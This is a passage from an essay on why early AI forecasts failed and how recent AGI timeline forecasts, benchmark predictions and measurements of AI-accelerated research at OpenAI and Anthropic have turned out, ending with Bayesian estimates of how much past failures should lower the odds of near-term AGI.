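The agents' skill may also extend beyond code. According to TechRadar, OpenAI estimates that between August and October 2026 its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. But the communication and analytical tasks may simply have been easier.

The 1960s researchers had much less evidence to forecast from, because a chess program could only play chess. A forecaster today can at least check whether a model that improves at coding also improves at other tasks. So far, improvement has carried over to some tasks but not others.

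### Perception, movement and other easy things

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He explained this pattern, known as *Moravec's paradox*, by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so these skills are extremely complex but feel effortless. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they aren't very good at it.

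Moravec's paradox suggests a simple way for early forecasters to have gone wrong. Their programs succeeded surprisingly soon at tasks that educated people find difficult, such as proving theorems, but the robot Shakey could barely get down a corridor. Anyone who judged the remaining tasks by how hard people find them would have wrongly concluded that most of the work was done.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four fallacies, including this one and the first-step fallacy. The other two are using words that make a program sound more capable than it is, and assuming that intelligence is all in the brain, when it may depend on having a body and living among other people.

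Machines have since become much better at perception. Phones recognise faces, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Robots still struggle with ordinary housework, which counts against forecasts of HLMI much more than against forecasts of AGI that cover only intellectual work.

Even so, some intellectual skills may be like perception. Researchers at OpenAI told the company that its agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Experienced researchers often notice that something is wrong with a result before they can say what. If this kind of judgement is as complex as seeing, even a forecast limited to office work could be too early, for the reason Moravec gave.

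Success rates at OpenAI also vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to when agents will be able to do all of these tasks.

### Too little computing power

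Moravec also thought that early AI researchers had far too little computing power, and he tried to work out how much they would have needed. The calculation in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) starts from the retina, because engineers already had programs that did roughly the same job:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
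2. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

According to Moravec, AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran at about 10⁶ instructions per second, which was a hundred million times too slow. If he is right, Simon and Minsky couldn't have met their forecast dates with any program. The Dartmouth proposal had said nearly the opposite, that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs for the machines of 1955.

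Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives another reason to think that computing power mattered more than researchers expected. Researchers kept building human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, which helped at first. But in each case, general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did much better. Learning also eases the combinatorial explosion, because a system that has learned which moves are promising can ignore most of the others without hand-written rules.

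Lack of computing power is the explanation least useful to today's critics. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, and AI companies use many thousands of these chips together. An operation isn't the same as an instruction, and Moravec's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also assumes that a part of the brain does work in proportion to its size, and that matching the brain is enough, which Mitchell would dispute. Even so, a hundred-million-fold shortage of computing power is no longer a plausible reason for AGI to be late.

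Computing power could still slow progress, though less severely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), its first report on how agents affect its research, calls computing power a limit on progress that may become more important as others disappear. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, argues that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, because companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning. They could multiply that spending quickly while it was a small share of their total. Once it is a large share, it can't grow much faster than the total, so the writer expects slower progress from 2026 or 2027. If so, a forecaster who extends the recent trend without accounting for this limit would be too optimistic.

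### Effort and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between predictions that AI will come through "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, and predictions that it needs new and unexpected insights. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games involve plenty of creative work, yet their publishers usually miss release dates by only a tolerable amount. Insight is much harder to predict. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has been open since 1859, and mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will prove it. They at least know exactly what they have to prove, whereas nobody knows what insight AGI would need, if it needs one.

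Armstrong and Sotala apply this to a common type of forecast they call "Moore's law hence AI", in which machines reach human intelligence once computers match some property of the brain. Such a forecast treats AI purely as a matter of grind, so it is valid only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is necessary, and forecasters often skip that step. Moravec's calculation can explain why AI didn't arrive by 1980, but it doesn't show that AI will arrive when computers are fast enough.

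Early researchers did not know how people think, so it was unclear how they could build a machine that thinks like a person. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, most of them believed they would overcome this problem "within a matter of years". By 1977, McCarthy was asking for his 1.7 Einsteins first and the big project only afterwards.

LeCun thinks AGI still needs a fundamental new insight, because he believes language models are the wrong method. Forecasts that extend METR's chart assume either that it doesn't or that insights will come often enough to keep the trend going. The second assumption has a precedent in Moore's Law, which needed many inventions, but so many engineers were working on the problem that their combined progress was fairly predictable.

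Recent progress in AI looks somewhat like this. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, write that the large improvements of 2025 came mostly without larger training runs. Companies had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems step by step. Progress therefore depended on a new idea, not only on more spending, and the idea came in time to keep benchmark scores rising. We can't tell from a trend line whether the next idea will also come in time.

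### Can AI do the remaining work?

Forecasters in the 1960s could only speculate about machines that speed up AI research, but researchers have now measured the effect. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

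There are good reasons to be careful with this result:

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before publication, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.
- Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.
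- The index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison.
- Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

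Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. If the average employee were 12 times as productive and nothing else held the company back, its models would be improving much more than twice as fast.

METR's result matters most if the remaining work is laborious but needs no new ideas. Doing that work twice as fast would cut ten years to five, and further acceleration would cut it more. If AGI needs an insight that nobody has had, faster coding helps much less, unless AI can also come up with the insight. Faster coding could still help somewhat, because researchers who can test ideas faster will find the good ones sooner.

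People still seem to supply most of the important ideas. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. His post is reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026.

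For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the answers were a little different. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas while talking to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, quotes one of them as saying that they still have better judgement about which ideas deserve attention, but are not at all sure this will last. These are a few people's recollections, and a person who discusses an idea with an agent for hours may not remember who thought of what. They suggest that AI is starting to contribute ideas, but they don't show that it can replace researchers.

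### The incentive to promise

Simon and Newell's confident predictions helped attract the Pentagon's money, although both men seem to have believed them. Bostrom noted that a date about twenty years away is also safe for the forecaster, and Armstrong and Sotala add that it brings credit for working on something important. They also point out that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right. Most people who predict human-level AI never find out, so even an honest forecaster has little chance to learn.

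The financial incentives are now far larger. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the best score on METR's chart, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to keep the line rising. Anthropic invited METR to examine its research while preparing to go public. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress to withhold the evidence. McCandlish had defended the cuts on the day METR's report came out, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate, which would increase the risks. His reasons may be sincere, but the public still has to take METR's word for the result.

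The choice of words can also oversell a system. Mitchell borrowed this point from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then forgot that the name was only a hope. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same report, OpenAI admits that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, but they also learn the job and may one day run the lab, and OpenAI's definition doesn't include that kind of development.

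Incentives don't explain everything that companies publish. OpenAI released the 25% success rate along with the 79% one. METR, which accepts free computing credits but no money from the big AI companies, publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So the incentive to promise is a good reason to discount what executives say about AGI, but a much weaker reason to discount outside measurements.

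### Causes and verdicts

Two of the six causes clearly still operate, one of them mainly for forecasts that include physical work.

| Cause | Did it mislead early forecasters? | Does it operate in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First-step fallacy | Yes | **Undecided.** Models keep improving on longer tasks, but real work lags well behind tests |
| One skill taken as the core of intelligence | Yes | **Undecided.** Nobody knows how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement |
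| Moravec's paradox | Yes | Yes for physical work; **undecided** for tacit skills such as research taste |
| Too little computing power | Very probably | No, though the cost of more could slow progress |
| Missing insight treated as effort | Yes | **Undecided.** People still supply most of the central ideas |
| Incentive to promise | Probably, alongside sincere belief | Yes, with much more money at stake |

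## How have AI forecasts of the last ten years turned out?

If forecasters are still as wrong as Simon and Minsky were, the failed-forecast argument gets stronger, because nobody can blame recent misses on the computers of 1960. Many forecasts made since 2015 gave dates that have now passed. Most of the best-known ones predicted progress too early, but many forecasts of AI test scores predicted it too late.

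### Promises that missed their dates

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

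In a June 2026 interview that Townhall quotes, Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. He said demand for scans rises when they get cheaper. If AI lets radiologists read scans twice as fast and doctors then order twice as many, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. He also said he had misunderstood the job, because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans. Hinton says AI is now taking over that part of the work, so he was much less wrong about neural networks than about hospitals and what radiologists do.

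Townhall concludes that politicians shouldn't regulate AI on the basis of guesses even less informed than Hinton's. It also makes its own forecast, that AI will "first and foremost boost productivity".

Several forecasts about self-driving cars failed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list of 44 failed forecasts, includes Elon Musk's promises of a coast-to-coast autonomous drive in 2017 and a million robotaxis in 2020. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected autonomous cars to provide most of its rides by 2021 and private car ownership to be nearly over by 2025. Driverless taxis arrived later than promised and on a much smaller scale. These misses count more against AI forecasters than Hinton's does, because they were largely about what the machines could do. Handling rare events as well as ordinary traffic took years longer than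 the early demonstrations suggested.

Musk has also given dates for something like AGI. In 2020 he expected "vastly smarter" AI within five years. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", according to Marcus (2026) in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Both deadlines were in 2025. Marcus judges that the second forecast failed, and points out that models still made things up in 2026. In August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His date therefore moved back two years in 28 months, close to the one year per year implied by the saying that AI is always twenty years away. The two forecasts aren't quite the same, though, because the new one excludes physical work.

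In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. He didn't make clear whether he meant all code or only the code at companies like his.

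If Amodei meant all code, his 90% forecast was wrong by a wide margin, since Keenable puts later public estimates at major companies at around 25–30%. Amodei has since said that the 90% figure is true within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, which doesn't establish 90% even eight months after the deadline. Still, that is much closer than Simon's chess forecast, which was off by thirty years. The same document reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

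Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027, a forecast that can't be judged yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that it will be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027". It also notes that Anthropic hasn't said clearly how likely it considers the forecast.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote more cautiously in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, says this didn't happen. Agents had become good at programming, but nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work, and ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Newport concludes that people should stop reacting to predictions and respond to what AI can do now. That isn't always possible,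 since a student deciding whether to become a radiologist, for example, has to rely on some forecast, even if it is only that nothing will change.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%.

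Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, admitted in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. He moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to about 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. A Google DeepMind system reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. But the institute's newer expert panel also underestimated AI on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The panel's median forecast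 was a score of 14%, and the actual score on one problem set was 33%.

Some people close to the industry have underestimated progress too. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's staff, hadn't expected the speedup.

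Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18. Todd says he also underestimated progress, although many readers had accused him of repeating company hype in his 2025 article on AGI by 2030.

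Todd's rule is lenient on the company leaders. A forecast that takes three times as long as promised to come true is a bad one for anyone who planned around the date. For a forecast of AGI in five years, the same factor would mean fifteen. Even under this rule, Amodei's forecast fails if he meant all code, unless the industry's figure rose very sharply after the estimates Keenable cites.

Hubert Dreyfus, the usual older example of a sceptic who was too cautious, doesn't belong on a list of missed deadlines because he didn't set one. Keenable lists him for a forecast about chess in the 1960s, but in 1965 he wrote that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him, and AI researchers treated the game as a refutation. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the day, not predicted what later ones would do. His theory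 did imply that a program relying on search would struggle against the best human players, and Deep Blue's victory is evidence against that.

### What lists of misses leave out

Only two of Keenable's 44 forecasts count as too pessimistic: Dreyfus's forecast and Rodney Brooks's prediction that the era of deep learning would end by 2020. This count doesn't show that AI forecasts err towards optimism 42 times out of 44.

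That conclusion doesn't follow, because Keenable includes a forecast only if its deadline passed without the predicted result. If 60 out of 100 dated forecasts came true, the list would contain only the other 40 and look like a record of constant error. The method also picks up optimists' mistakes more readily than sceptics'. Optimists tend to say that AI will do something by a certain year, which is easy to mark as missed. Sceptics often say that AI won't do it for a long time, and nobody can add a forecast without a date to the list.

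Keenable acknowledges many of these problems, including that its list isn't a census, that some entries rest on doubtful readings, and that one person can appear several times. Musk alone accounts for six entries. One of its caveats also casts doubt on the count of two pessimists. The chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, won in 1978, and lost a later extension of the bet. Because he was betting against the machines, the bet he lost was also a forecast that proved too pessimistic.

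Boys Who Cried AI has the same bias, because its *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) has no category for forecasts that came true. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, so his collection may be biased in the opposite direction.

### A survey with the questions fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid much of this bias by choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey designed this way. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what several figures would be at the end of that year.

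| What they predicted | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; an expert baseline scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
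| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The OSWorld forecast was nearly 13 points below the corrected result of 72.6%. Epoch AI called it "fairly close" before the correction, when the result stood at 66.3%.

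Most of the forecasters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Critics accuse people like these of hype, but overall their benchmark forecasts weren't too optimistic.

This is a good result for short-range forecasting, but it doesn't show that the same people are right about AGI. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did only slightly better than those who expected it by 2030. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still differ by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

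### Tests and practical use

Some sceptics accept that AI has beaten expectations on tests and games, but say that optimists have been wrong whenever they predicted that AI would do something useful. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly says that people who expected AI to improve quickly were clearly right, but that those who expected it to transform the world still have to explain where the growth and the job losses are. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect.

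The failed promises fit this pattern fairly well. Hinton, Zimmer and Altman all overestimated practical change, while the cautious forecasters were caught out by mathematics problems and programming contests. There are exceptions on both sides, however:

- Simon was thirty years too early about chess, which is a game. The pattern may hold for the last ten years, but it isn't a general law.
- Forecasters expected too much of SWE-Bench Verified, a test.
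- They expected only about half the revenue that AI companies achieved. Epoch AI considers this a possible counterexample to Patel.
- They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and the company did.

Revenue can overstate how useful a product is, because people also pay for entertainment and companies pay for tools they hope will be useful later. But programming is a clear case where practical use followed the tests quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which companies buy to get work done.

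Benchmark results are probably easier to forecast than practical use, because forecasters can extend the trend in past scores and companies train their models to do well on benchmarks. Practical use depends on many things that no trend line covers, such as how often a system makes an expensive mistake, what the law allows, and whether customers buy more when prices fall. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on real-world effects for this reason.

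AGI is defined by what machines can do, so it matters which of these obstacles caused a forecast to miss. If AI could read every scan and hospitals still hired more radiologists, a forecast of fewer radiology jobs would be wrong, but a forecast that AI could read scans would be right. Self-driving cars that couldn't handle unusual traffic lacked the ability itself, and a forecaster who overestimated AI's ability to drive could easily overestimate its ability to do research. Slow economic growth is hard to interpret because it could result from limits in AI's abilities or from obstacles to using them.

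### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most closely watched forecast of recent years. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over all programming at leading companies and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI.

A note later added to AI 2027 says that 2027 was its authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. Readers can easily mistake the title for a claim that AGI would probably arrive by 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

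*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the measurable quantities in the scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI also reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months late. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

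That grade has since improved. A preliminary update in July 2026 put the pace at 75%, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. Still, few forecasters publish enough numbers for anyone to calculate such a grade.

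AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has also published the history of its authors' median dates for AGI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | 2030 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

(Kokotajlo's figure in the first row was for a "point of no return", not for AGI itself.)

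Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast date slipped by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Both dates receded more than three times as fast as the saying implies. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared the old modal year with a new median, and had attributed to Kokotajlo model results that used Lifland's assumptions. Comparing 2027 with December 2030 does make the delay look like nearly four years, but the delay is still large after correcting for this.

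After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said the predictions of AI doom had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI, according to *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of an MIT Technology Review article by Lovely. A disappointing release in 2025 can make a forecast for 2027 less likely to come true, but it can't disprove it.

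In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements from METR and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6. By August he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

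In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will exist before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. By METR's figures, progress sped up by 90% and AI accounted for about 80% of that increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the original scenario, AI research reaches that speed five months later. The forecasters' own model had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and even its most aggressive version, from less than three months earlier, had put the chance of such a speed-up at under 4%.

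The forecasters who made the best-known early forecast were surprised by how fast one thing progressed. They checked the new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. These checks aren't independent, because several rely on information from Anthropic, and METR says the evidence it saw there had more than one plausible interpretation. The forecasters also say they published in a hurry and may have made errors. Naam objects that the original scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100, although he grants that the forecasters had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work.

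I. J. Good's dates moved later each time he revised them after 1962. Kokotajlo's have moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, which looks more like a strong reaction to new evidence than a fixed bias. Changes of several years within ten months also show that the evidence does little to narrow down the date.

The latest forecast may be hard to score even after 2027 ends, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown. If they do slow down and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition wasn't met, though critics will probably still count the forecast as a failure.

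## How much should past failures lower the odds of AGI soon?

Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions can inform estimates of when AGI will arrive, how reliable its forecasters are, or how hard it is to build. Each estimate needs its own calculation, and the answers differ a lot. Here, AGI is "near" if it will arrive within the next twenty years. Numbers without a named source are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

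### What a missed deadline rules out

AGI did not arrive by 1985, the later of the two deadlines people give for Simon's best-known forecast. That would be true whether AGI is going to arrive in 2030 or in 2090, so the missed deadline can't help anyone choose between those years.

Suppose that in 1960 somebody gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 1985, a 20% chance of arriving around 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving around 2090. When 1985 passes without AGI, only the two later dates remain, and their original chances add up to 60%. The chance of AGI around 2030 therefore rises from 20% to 33% (20/60), and the chance of AGI around 2090 rises from 40% to 67% (40/60). AGI is still twice as likely to arrive around 2090 as around 2030.

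The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the missed deadline is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. A critic who wants to lower the odds has to argue that the missed deadline is also evidence about the forecasters or the difficulty of the problem.

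### How much to believe the next forecast

Suppose a listener gives AGI a 10% chance of being near before hearing from any expert, and that experts say "near" 90% of the time when AGI is near and 10% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, AGI is near in 100, and the experts say so in 90 of them. They also say "near" in 90 of the 900 situations where it isn't. The experts are therefore right in half of the 180 situations where they say "near", so hearing it raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 50%.

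If the listener studies the old forecasts and decides that experts say "near" half the time when AGI isn't near, the false alarms rise from 90 to 450. The experts are then right in 90 of the 540 cases where they say "near", so their forecast raises the chance only to about 17%.

| How often experts say "near" when it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that AGI is near once they say so |
|---|---|---|
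| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 27% | 3.3 | 27% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, experts say "near" 90% of the time whether or not AGI is near, so their forecast tells the listener nothing and the estimate stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if experts were less likely to say "near" when AGI is near than when it isn't. Past failures can't show that, because they all come from periods when AGI wasn't near. They are evidence of how often experts say "near" in such periods, but the 90% figure for when AGI is near remains a guess.

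A bad record still matters. A listener who had trusted the experts and put the odds of AGI soon at 50% should drop to 17%. But the drop only removes the confidence the listener had gained from the experts' word.

The 27% in the table is the share of Michie's respondents who wrongly expected human-level machines within twenty years. Someone who knew only the famous quotations would put this false-alarm rate close to 100%, and it may have been much higher than 27% among leading researchers around 1960.

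A listener today also has reasons for caution that don't depend on AI's history. Muehlhauser thinks an outsider in the 1950s and 1960s had less reason to dismiss technical experts' predictions, because most of the studies showing how poorly experts forecast came later. Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions under which experts tend to judge well or badly, and AI forecasting mostly meets the conditions for bad judgment. But *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, notes that we can't infer from this how much harder AI is to predict than other things, so it is a reason to trust the forecasts less but not a source of a number for the table.

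Adding more experts provides less evidence than it might seem, because AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another. If ten experts with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 all said "near", and each had reached that view independently, the ratios would multiply to about 357 and raise the chance from 10% to about 98%. Nobody should believe that result, since ten researchers who influence one another may provide little more evidence than one.

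An expert's forecast is stronger evidence when it has changed, because an expert who says "twenty years" every year would have said it this year whatever had happened in AI. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' surveys put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so they weren't just repeating a prediction that it was near. They could still be overreacting to a run of impressive products.

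Readers can also distrust forecasters' dates without distrusting everything else they say. Armstrong and Sotala separate dated forecasts from conditional ones, such as economist Robin Hanson's claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Simon's missed deadline isn't evidence against that claim.

### How hard the problem has turned out to be

Seventy years of work without AGI is some evidence that AGI is hard to build, and would be even if nobody had ever predicted a date. How strong the evidence is depends on how easy one expected the work to be.

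*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives one way to calculate how much past failures should lower the odds. It treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Before the first year, a person's best guess at that chance is 1/*N*. In the simplest version, this is like having already seen *N* imaginary years of research, exactly one of which succeeded. After *n* real years without success, the record is one success in *N* + *n* years, so the guess falls to 1/(*N* + *n*).

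The chance of AGI within the next *m* years follows from this:

1. The chance that next year fails is 1 − 1/(*N* + *n*), which equals (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*).
2. If it does fail, *n* goes up by one, so the chance that the year after fails too is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1).
3. The chance that all *m* years fail is the product of *m* such fractions. The bottom of each cancels the top of the next, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).
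4. The chance of success within *m* years is 1 minus that, or *m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

The table shows this formula's results for the twenty years (*m* = 20) after 1956 (*n* = 0) and after 2026 (*n* = 70).

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Within 20 years, as seen in 1956 | Within 20 years, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 22% |
| 1/21 | 50% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
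| 1/1000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

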